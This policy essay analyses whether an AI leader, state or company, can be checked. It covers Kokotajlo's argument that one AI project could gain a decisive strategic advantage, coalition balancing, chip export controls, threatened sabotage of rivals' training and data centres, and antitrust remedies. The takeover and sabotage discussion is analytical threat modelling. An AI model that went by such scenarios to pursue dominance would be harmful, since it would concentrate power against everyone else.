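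Rivals also caught up by means that may not be available in the future. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project supplied details of a working design, and everyone learned from the explosions of 1945 that a bomb was possible. Better security could have lengthened the American monopoly. Keeping secret that the bomb worked would have lengthened it further, but that is hard to do after using it in a war.

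A lead can also end without having given its holder much power. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This was partly a choice. In 1946 the American government proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. But the United States also had only 13 bombs in 1947, by Norris and Kristensen's count, too few to be confident of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. We can therefore learn little from this monopoly about what a government would do with a short lead that was easier to use.

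### A short lead when progress is fast

All these leads date from times when technology improved at an ordinary pace. As with the lag between AI developers, a lead of the same length is worth more when progress is faster, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo built an argument on this. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from a prediction that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument then has three steps:

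1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power could on several occasions have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years contains as much progress as 30 years did then.
3. Leads of that length are common, and one AI project could keep its lead by hiding its discoveries, since spies and leaks won't become 10 to 100 times faster too.

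He concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, conjectures that one ship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the previous type. This is an exaggeration, since Germany still took six older battleships to fight at Jutland ten years after the Dreadnought was launched. Colonial conquest gives the conjecture some support, because Europeans often had a lead of many decades. But Japan adopted steamships about 88 years after the United States, by Comin and Hobijn's estimate, and nobody conquered it.

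Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in the third step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research is like the wind because it advances every project.

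A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one project starts a year ahead of its rival, and progress then becomes 10 times faster. The leader makes 10% of its advances in secret, and everything else it uses is public. The rival has only the public advances. Counting in years of progress at the old speed:

lead = 1 + speed × share made in secret × years elapsed

After three years the lead has grown from 1 to 4 years of old progress (1 + 10 × 0.1 × 3). But the lead has shrunk in time, because the rival now covers 9 years of old progress every year and needs only about five months to reach the leader's current position. The lead is also far below the 30 years that Kokotajlo's argument requires.

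| Speed of progress | Share made in secret | Lead after three years | Lead if the rival learns each secret after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 4 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 times | 30% | 10 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 times | 10% | 31 years | 5 years |
| 100 times | 30% | 91 years | 15 years |

A lead of ordinary length passes the 30-year mark only at the top of Kokotajlo's range of speeds, and only if the leader keeps its secrets for years. If the rival learns each secret after six months, no lead in the table comes close to 30 years. The time it takes secrets to leak therefore matters as much as the speed of progress. Kokotajlo still thinks such a takeover is probably more likely with AI than in the past, because leaks may not speed up as much as research does. He also suggests that a company doing 30% of the important research when the acceleration began would probably have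 enough of a lead. The table supports this at 100 times the old speed but not at 10.

Even a sufficiently large lead might not last long enough to be useful. In the third row, the rival needs only about four months to reach the leader's current position. In that time, the leader would have to turn its discoveries into weapons or another source of power, and factories may not speed up as much as research does.

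## Whether rival states can combine against a leader

A leader stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals combined. The United States earns about a quarter of world income, so all other countries together earn about three times as much. Political scientists call it balancing when weaker states arm themselves or form alliances to check the strongest one.

The best-known theory of balancing comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own survival. A weaker state therefore fears the leader more than it fears the others, and prefers to join the weaker of two coalitions. It can also copy the leader's methods and build up its own forces. If Waltz is right, a leading state meets more resistance the further ahead it gets,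 which limits its lead.

### What history shows

Waltz believed that rival states combined against a leader in every century, but most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions eventually defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked at eight cases elsewhere, including the Assyrian empire, ancient India, the rise of Rome and East Asia before 1900. They repeatedly found that one state came to dominate the rest.

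A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), widened the comparison to more than forty groups of states over 7,500 years. It found that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, according to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019). The book counts decades, so a single empire that lasted for centuries weighs heavily in the total. Even so, Europe looks unusual in never having had one dominant power.

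China is the most extreme case of rivals failing to stop a leader. Seven large kingdoms fought over it in the Warring States period, and alliances broke the power of two early leaders, Wei and Qi. The kingdom of Qin joined the alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BC, which removed its own strongest rival. When Qin later began to conquer its neighbours one by one, Qi mostly stood aside, and Qin took it last. By 221 BC Qin ruled the whole area as a single empire, and the system of rival kingdoms never returned.

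#### Why coalitions fail

Kaufman and his co-editors blame free riding for much of the failure of rival states to combine against a leader. Suppose that five states would each lose 100 if a leader took over, and that each can spend 20 to raise the chance of stopping it by 10 percentage points. One state's spending is worth 50 to the five together but only 10 to that state, so none of them spends. If all five spent 20, each would gain 50 in return.

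States are also often unsure which rival is the main threat. Several may be trying to dominate at once, and an alliance against one can help another, as the alliance against Qi helped Qin. A strong state far away can also seem less dangerous than a weaker one across the border, so a country may help the distant state defeat the nearby one, even if the distant state goes on to dominate the whole system.

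The leader can discourage a coalition by offering rewards to states that stay out of it. Some states go further and join the stronger side for a share of the gains, as the political scientist Randall Schweller described in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). States that try to copy the leader can also fail, because the necessary reforms usually hurt powerful people at home.

#### Land powers and sea powers

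Whether states combine also seems to depend on the type of leader. Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that Europe's great powers regularly combined against a land power that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading land powers, which suggests that coalitions form late.

Sea powers met much less resistance. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) studied alliances over five centuries and found that greater concentration of naval power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want their rivals' territory, so other great powers have less to fear from them. The United States has been the leading sea power since the Second World War,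 so the lack of a large coalition against it after the Cold War isn't surprising.

However, only a handful of states have been leading sea powers since 1500, and Britain and the United States held that position for much of that time. Other states may also have allied with the leading power because it was generous or hard to resist, and a count of alliances can't distinguish these motives from a lack of fear.

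*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva post by the political scientist Daniel Nexon about his review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version may hold, in which states feel pressure to balance but don't necessarily achieve a balance. Rivals may therefore try to combine against an AI leader, but nobody should rely on them to succeed.

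### When the weaker side fights harder

A weaker side doesn't always need to match the leader's resources. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, pointed out that poorer contenders often gain ground in a struggle because they have reason to put a larger part of what they have into it. In his model, which Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, has turned into computer code, each side divides its resources between producing income and fighting over it. A standard contest formula then divides the total income:

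leader's share = F<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> / (F<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> + F<sub>2</sub><sup>m</sup>)

F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are what the leader and the follower spend on fighting, and m measures how decisive that spending is. If the leader spends twice as much as the follower, it gets 67% of the income when m is 1 and 98% when m is 6.

Suppose that the leader has 100 and the follower 50, that every unit not spent on fighting produces one unit of income, and that each side spends whatever is best for itself given what the other spends. The results are:

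| Decisiveness (m) | Leader spends on fighting | Follower spends on fighting | Income left to divide | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

When m is 1, a two-to-one lead in resources disappears. Both sides are fighting over the same income, so they have equal reason to fight and spend the same amount. That amount is three quarters of the follower's resources but three eighths of the leader's. When m is 6, the follower spends everything it has and still falls further behind, because the leader can afford to spend slightly more and a slight advantage wins most of the income. The lead grows from two-to-one to three-to-one. In this example, the lead shrinks when m is below about 4.3 and grows when m is above it.

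Fighting is very wasteful in both cases, since the two sides could have produced 150 between them in peace. The model puts all income at stake, while real states can usually keep most of what they produce, but it is still useful for thinking about AI. Bargaining over licence fees or tariffs is probably a mild contest, in which a determined follower can do well. A war between autonomous weapons might be very decisive if slightly better systems nearly always beat slightly worse ones. Nuclear weapons make superior strength less decisive, because even a much weaker state that has them can do unbearable damage.

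### The timing problem

A coalition that is stronger than the leader today may not be stronger by the time it acts. Let the coalition start with three times the leader's resources, and let g be the leader's advantage in yearly growth. Then:

coalition's resources ÷ leader's resources = 3 × e<sup>−gt</sup>

The ratio falls to one after t = ln 3 / g, or about 1.1/g years. If only half of the coalition's resources count, because some members hold back or are too far away to help, the starting ratio is 1.5 and the time falls to about 0.4/g years.

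| Leader's growth advantage | Years until the margin is gone | Years if only half of the coalition's resources count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 55 | 20 |
| 5 points | 22 | 8 |
| 10 points | 11 | 4 |
| 26 points | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 points | 2.2 | 0.8 |

If a leader grows 2 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, they have at least a generation to debate the threat while their combined power still exceeds the leader's. If it grows 26 points faster, roughly the pace of the hundredfold leads in Sytsma's simulations, they have about four years.

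A steady advantage of 26 points would be obvious within a year, but a compounding lead is harder to notice in time because it begins small. Suppose the advantage is 1 point in the first year and doubles every year. For the first two years, it looks like an ordinary good spell. By the end of the fourth year it has reached 8 points and is obvious, yet the coalition still has 2.6 times the leader's resources. The coalition loses its whole margin during the seventh year, so its members have less than three years to agree on a response, pay for it and carry it out, and less than two if only half of their resources count. Large weapons programmes often take longer than that.

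The members would have more time only if they acted while the advantage still looked ordinary. Most past leads faded without any help from a coalition, so acting early would often waste money, and it could turn a harmless leader into an enemy. Sytsma recommends preparing options in advance, since the window for action may be shorter than governments' usual policy cycles. This is sensible advice, but the members would still have to decide before they had the evidence.

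### Chips as leverage

The quickest way to slow an AI leader would be to withhold something it can't make for itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. In principle, these three small or medium-sized economies could stop the American build-up of compute.

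In practice, the leader has used this supply chain against the follower. In October 2022, the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on equipment the following year. American allies have little wish to impose similar restrictions on the United States, because they rely on it for military protection. ASML's machines also contain American technology, which gives the American government a legal basis for restricting where they go.

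The export controls appear to have held back Chinese hardware much more than Chinese models, which trail American models by only months. The controls don't account for the whole hardware gap, since American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and smuggling has offset some of the effect. They have also given Chinese chip makers a protected home market, and so pushed China to build up its own strength, as Waltz's theory predicts.

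A coalition that withholds goods has a free-rider problem, because each supplier earns more if it sells. Even the United States wavered in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

China has shown that a follower can use the same tactic. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. In October 2025, it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of them. After Trump and Xi Jinping met three weeks later, China suspended the new rules and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export controls, both for a year. China has something the leader can't easily do without, but this advantage is unlikely to last forever, because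 each threat to cut off supplies gives the other side more reason to build its own mines and factories.

### Threats of sabotage

A follower might also protect itself by threatening to sabotage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any state close to dominating through AI should expect such threats. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with training, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. Fear of sabotage would keep each state from seeking dominance.

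If sabotage worked, it would avoid two of the problems that defeat coalitions. A single state can carry it out without waiting for allies, so it cannot fail because other states free ride. It also costs little compared with what it destroys, so a follower could still afford it after falling far behind in income.

But the follower has to know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a new algorithm. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a missile launch, but AI capability rises gradually, so a government would have to decide how much progress was too much. If it set the limit too low, it might attack an ordinary commercial project.

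Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so secret tampering may set them back only weeks if they discover it. A bombed data centre would take much longer to replace, but bombing a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the leader may not believe its rival would dare. The leader can also threaten the rival's projects, probably with better tools, since AI that finds weaknesses in software helps with both attack and defence.

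A threat can deter without being certain. Suppose a follower would detect half of all dangerous projects and could stop half of those it detected. A leader would then have a 25% chance of losing its investment, which might be enough to discourage a company or a cautious government. A government that expected victory to be permanent might well accept that risk. Such deterrence therefore seems weakest in the case that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors, unless the follower can add a punishment that the leader fears more than losing the project.

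### Middle powers and the two leaders

Countries other than the United States and China have a great deal of income but not much compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, they have about 18% of the compute sold since 2022, or 28% if China is included. Together with China, they have three times the income of the United States but less than half its compute.

Money could close some of this gap, but the sums so far are small. In February 2025, the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Five American companies spent about ten times that much on capital investment in a single quarter of 2026.

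Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or be at the mercy of the great powers. On AI, most have instead sought partnership with America. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a huge data-centre campus with American companies in return for better access to Nvidia's chips. That December, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the supply chain for AI. Levy and Thompson found that states behave the same way towards a leading sea power, partnering with it rather than combining against it.

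Contracting with the leader may be a reasonable choice for each country individually, because a country with little compute gains more from a good contract with the leader than from an alliance with others in the same position. Middle powers can still cooperate on a smaller scale, for example by buying compute jointly or adapting open models to their own languages. That would improve their terms as customers, but it would not stop the leader from growing faster than they do.

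The two leading states have begun talks about AI. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, Axios reported. China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue, and the next exchange is due by November. Such talks could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, or attacks a harmless project. They could also help both sides agree on limits, although these would need inspections that neither has yet accepted. The talks are less reassuring for countries outside them, because a follower that gets a satisfactory deal from the leader has less reason to join others in opposing it.

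### How AI changes the odds

Some features of AI make balancing easier than it was for the rivals of Qin or Napoleon. A few suppliers can hold up chip production, whereas older alliances needed many armies. This weakens the free-rider problem. If one state in the earlier example could raise the chance of stopping the leader by 60 percentage points instead of 10, it would get a benefit worth 60 from spending 20, so it would spend the 20 whatever the others did. Allies can also share copies of a model without losing it, and the largest data centres are too big and use too much power to hide.

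Other changes help the leader. Europe's balance survived partly because new powers kept joining from outside, above all Russia and the United States, but today's system already covers the whole world, so there are no outside powers left to join. AI could also shorten the time available for forming a coalition from decades to a few years. Even a coalition's strongest tool, cutting off the leader's supply of new chips, works slowly because the leader keeps the chips it already owns.

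Other states may also come to fear the leader too late to combine against it. A country that sells AI looks like a sea power, since its customers profit from its lead and face no army at their borders. The leader can keep them friendly by offering cheap access and threatening to withdraw it from any state that joins a coalition. If the same AI systems later let it produce weapons on a scale no other state could match, it would look much more like the land powers that European states combined to stop. By then, its customers might depend on it too heavily to resist, even if their combined resources still exceeded its own.

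## Whether antitrust can check a leading AI company

Rival states need a coalition to restrain a leading country, but a single government can restrain a leading company with laws it already has. Competition law, or antitrust, gives it four main tools:

- blocking a merger, or allowing it only on conditions
- forbidding exclusionary conduct, such as paying shops not to stock a rival's product
- ordering a company to give rivals access to something they need, such as data or a network
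- breaking the company up

Antitrust law usually can't punish a company for being large. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, the government has to prove that a company gained or kept its monopoly by shutting rivals out. Google relies on this requirement in its appeal against a ruling that it monopolised internet search, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). European law puts extra duties on dominant companies, but it doesn't forbid dominance either.

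Antitrust law can address only some of the ways a leading AI company's advantage could compound. A court might stop a developer from paying phone makers to install only its assistant, because that excludes rivals. But it has no exclusion to forbid when a developer pulls ahead because its models help to build better models.

### From complaint to remedy

| Case | Complaint | Remedy or ruling | Years | Result |
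|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | 4.5 | Breakup into 34 companies |
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1984 | 9.1 | Breakup under a settlement |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4.5 | Limits on contracts, and a duty to share technical information |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4.9 | Ban on exclusive contracts, and a duty to share data |
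| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4.9 | The government lost |

Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil, but new oil fields and competitors had cut its share to under two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its breakup. Each shareholder received shares in all 34 resulting companies, and those shares soon rose sharply in value, so John D. Rockefeller and the other owners grew richer after their company had lost its lead.

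The AT&T case had the clearest effect on competition. The settlement separated local telephone service from long-distance service, so AT&T could no longer use its control of local lines to hold back long-distance rivals. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half in 1996. Some of the separated companies later merged, and in 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

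In the Microsoft case, the trial judge ordered a breakup and the appeals court overturned it. The eventual remedy came too late for Netscape, the browser company at the centre of the case, which had lost most of its users by 2002. Some people credit the case with making Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google, but nobody knows what Microsoft would otherwise have done.

Five years is a long time in AI. If the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will grow 900- to 2,700-fold in 4.9 years. ChatGPT came out two years after the government sued Google.

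### How AI changed the Google and Meta rulings

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and carriers more than $26 billion in 2021, largely to make its search engine the default. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia described a loop in which the deals kept queries and data away from rivals, Google used the extra data to improve its search engine, and the profits paid for more deals.

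In the Google search case, the government asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default positions. He refused both requests. He instead barred Google for six years from making exclusive contracts, including contracts for its AI assistant Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data and results with qualified competitors.

In his remedies ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." No witness at the first trial had called AI chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta found that AI companies had plenty of capital and that new ones could quickly reach tens of millions of users, so he thought it safer than before to let Google keep paying distributors. But OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in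 December 2024 and that Gemini had 7%.

Mehta also feared that a ban on payments could backfire. Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion from Google in 2022, would probably have kept Google as its default for free, because Apple's customers prefer Google. Google would then have kept the same queries and had billions more to spend on improving its products. A remedy meant to break a feedback loop can therefore strengthen it if customers have no good alternative.

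State governments argue on appeal that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). They claim, in effect, that the lead will keep compounding unless the court also removes Google's past gains. The appeals court will hear the Google and Meta cases in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Meanwhile, the data sharing hasn't started. At a hearing at the end of October 2026, six years after the complaint, Judge Mehta expressed concern that preparations were dragging on (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

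Delay helped Meta win its antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust authorities, sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The law firm Skadden explains in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) that the FTC had to prove a current or imminent violation, so past monopoly power wasn't enough. By the time of the ruling, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos recommended by AI systems. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube and had no monopoly.

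A company can use the profits from one market to enter another before it loses its dominance in the first. Advertising paid for most of the AI chips that Google and Meta now own. Both rulings can be read as evidence that technology erodes monopolies faster than courts do, but the weakening of the two companies' old monopolies doesn't show that they have lost the advantage those monopolies gave them.

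### Mergers, partnerships and chips

Authorities can act faster against mergers, because a buyer usually can't complete a large deal until they finish reviewing it. Delay then hurts the company instead of the government. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone. The EU and UK opened in-depth investigations, and the FTC also raised concerns (PYMNTS, *FTC has questions over Nvidia's Arm takeover*). Nvidia abandoned the deal 17 months after agreeing to it.

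The next big test for antitrust is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models. Nvidia agreed to the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that American officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI.

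Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects this promise to be central to the US and EU reviews. The promise would be hard to enforce, since Nvidia could support every chip and still make models run best on its own. The deal was still pending in November and was due to close in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI*.

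Many important AI deals aren't mergers in the legal sense. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six technology companies, as Kirkwood (2025) recounts in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. The CMA then examined the Microsoft, Amazon and Google investments individually and decided that none met the legal test for a merger. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff published a report in January 2025 on the risks of such partnerships, but the agency didn't sue to undo any of them.

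Companies can also hire a start-up's staff and license its technology instead of buying the start-up. Nvidia did this with the chip start-up Groq in December 2025, in a deal that Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* values at $20 billion. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that American authorities let a series of large technology and AI deals through in the first half of 2026 but signalled that they were watching hire-and-license deals.

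Small purchases can also fall below the threshold for automatic review. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia faces EU antitrust scrutiny over planned acquisition of AI startup Run*, the European Commission looked at Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, only after Italy's authority flagged it. The Commission then approved the deal without conditions, although civil society groups objected that Nvidia would use the software to reinforce its dominance in chips.

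The American investigation into Nvidia's conduct has lasted more than two years without a lawsuit. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, the chip shortage would have helped Nvidia win sales in another market.

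The EU has shown that an authority can act sooner. In December 2025, the Commission opened a case over Meta's decision to shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. Goodwin reports that the Commission imposed interim measures (temporary orders that apply before a final decision) in the first half of 2026, at most seven months later.

### Cutting the links between layers

AI reaches users through several layers: chips, cloud computing, models and distribution. Better models can attract more users, who bring in more revenue, which funds better models. If each of these three links turns a 1% larger lead into a 1.1% larger one, the 1% becomes 1.33% after a full round and the lead compounds. If a court halves the strength of one link, for example by banning exclusive distribution, the 1% becomes 0.67% and the lead fades. An authority therefore doesn't have to weaken every link or object to the company's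 success in any one layer.

This approach is limited if Moggi is right that concentration is built into the technology rather than a flaw in the market. In that case, very few companies could train a leading model even after a court stopped one of them from tying its layers together.

A second objection is that antitrust weakens a country's best company against foreign rivals. Supporters of the Hugging Face purchase say it would strengthen American open-source AI against China's. A breakup that halved a developer's compute would set it back by about three and a half months of recent progress, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The best open models lag by four months, so splitting a leading developer in two could use up most of its lead over foreign followers, even before counting the disruption.

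This objection is much weaker against the other tools, because banning exclusive contracts or blocking a merger doesn't take chips away from anyone. Cheaper chips and a choice of suppliers may also help a country more than a national champion would, if Ding is right that wide use of a technology matters more to a country than having the best inventor.

### Agreements to slow down

Competition law can also hinder developers who want to be more careful. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down until safety research catches up. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a pact to slow development could count as such an agreement.

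Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one to talk about safety and that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

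Whether AI companies can cooperate on safety without violating antitrust law depends largely on what they agree to do. American authorities said in 2014 that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing safety findings, but says it probably does not settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

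Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about a slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and are legal. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks AI developers hurt their case by asking for a slowdown. He says they could have proposed common safety tests and let any delay follow from those.

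FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries more about who would benefit. He said that asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

Simple arithmetic supports their concern about the combination. Suppose the leaders and a follower each improve by 16 points a year, and the follower trails by 8 points, or six months. If the leaders agree to improve by only 8 points a year and the follower doesn't slow down, it catches up in a year. If regulation holds everyone to 8 points a year, the follower still trails by 8 points, but needs a year instead of six months to reach the leaders' present position. A voluntary pact therefore tends to shrink the leaders' lead, while a pact with the force of law can preserve it. The legally binding pact may still be worth having if the danger is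 real, because a pact that outsiders can ignore does little for safety.

### When the check works

A remedy has to arrive before the loop has done most of its work. Suppose a leader starts twice as large as its follower, and the log gap grows at a rate of 0.3 a year until a court acts. The remedy then makes the gap shrink at 0.2 a year. Each year of delay takes a year and a half to undo:

| Remedy begins after | Ratio at that point | Years needed to return to 2 | Ratio after six years of the remedy |
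|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 22 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

A five-year case followed by a judgment that lasts six years, as with Google, would leave this leader further ahead than when the complaint was filed. Interim measures and merger reviews could fit into the first row. If the loop is slow or followers are already catching up, taking the usual five years to decide a case does much less harm.

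The authority also has to be willing to act against a company that its government values. A five-year American case always spans at least one presidential election. The Google case survived two changes of administration, so an election doesn't necessarily end a case. But the government investigating Nvidia also has close ties to it. NDTV notes that President Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, although nothing indicates that he is involved in the investigation. *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Nvidia, under pressure from the White House, brought Jensen Huang back eleven days after he resigned as chief executive in November 2026. Huang denies that Trump made a deal for his return.

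European authorities are independent of the White House, but Europe needs Nvidia's chips. "We have no alternative," the Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis says in Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*. This dependence makes it easier for the authorities to impose a fine than to issue an order that might interrupt supply.

Finally, rivals have to be able to take advantage of antitrust action. AT&T's long-distance competitors already had networks and customers when the breakup came, whereas it was too late to save Netscape. An earlier settlement, in 1956, required AT&T to license its existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out of the market.

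The Google remedy could face a similar problem. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that the shared data will help companies build a kind of search engine that nobody is likely to build any more. This may be too pessimistic, because AI companies also need search results to keep their answers accurate and current, and Google once turned down OpenAI's request for them. But a developer that can't get enough compute would benefit more from an order to rent out chips on equal terms, since search results can't replace them. During a shortage, though, any chips it gained would have to come from other customers.

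## How wealth buys political influence

Companies facing an antitrust case or a new AI law, and people with large fortunes to protect, have good reason to try to influence those who write and enforce the rules. If wealth buys influence and influence brings in more wealth, a lead could compound even if technology played no part. As with compute, though, the lead widens only if the richer side's gains from politics are more than proportional to its wealth.

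### What the money pays for

Campaign money is the most visible channel of influence. American law limits what a person can give to a candidate, but since 2010 political committees called super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. The money pays for advertising and may make the candidate grateful to donors. It doesn't win many votes in a general election. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, cite estimates that an extra $100,000 probably changes the result of a typical House race by no more than one percentage point.

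Interest groups pay lobbyists to talk to officials between elections. American groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, about ten times what their political action committees gave to campaigns. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mostly don't change legislators' minds. Instead, they supply research and draft amendments to legislators who already agree with them but lack the staff to do the work, so these allies can do more for the client. The return on a narrow issue can be very large. Raquel Alexander and colleagues estimated in 2009 that companies that lobbied for a tax break on foreign profits saved over $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying for it, but this estimate covers one successful campaign and leaves out those that failed.

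A rich person can also buy a newspaper or a social network and influence what its audience sees every day. Elon Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News on a town's cable system raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This effect is small but enough to decide a very close election.

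Companies also offer officials jobs and expertise. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients had been paying partly for access to one person. Expertise may matter more with AI, because few governments can test a leading model without help from its developer, which then advises its own regulator on which rules are practical.

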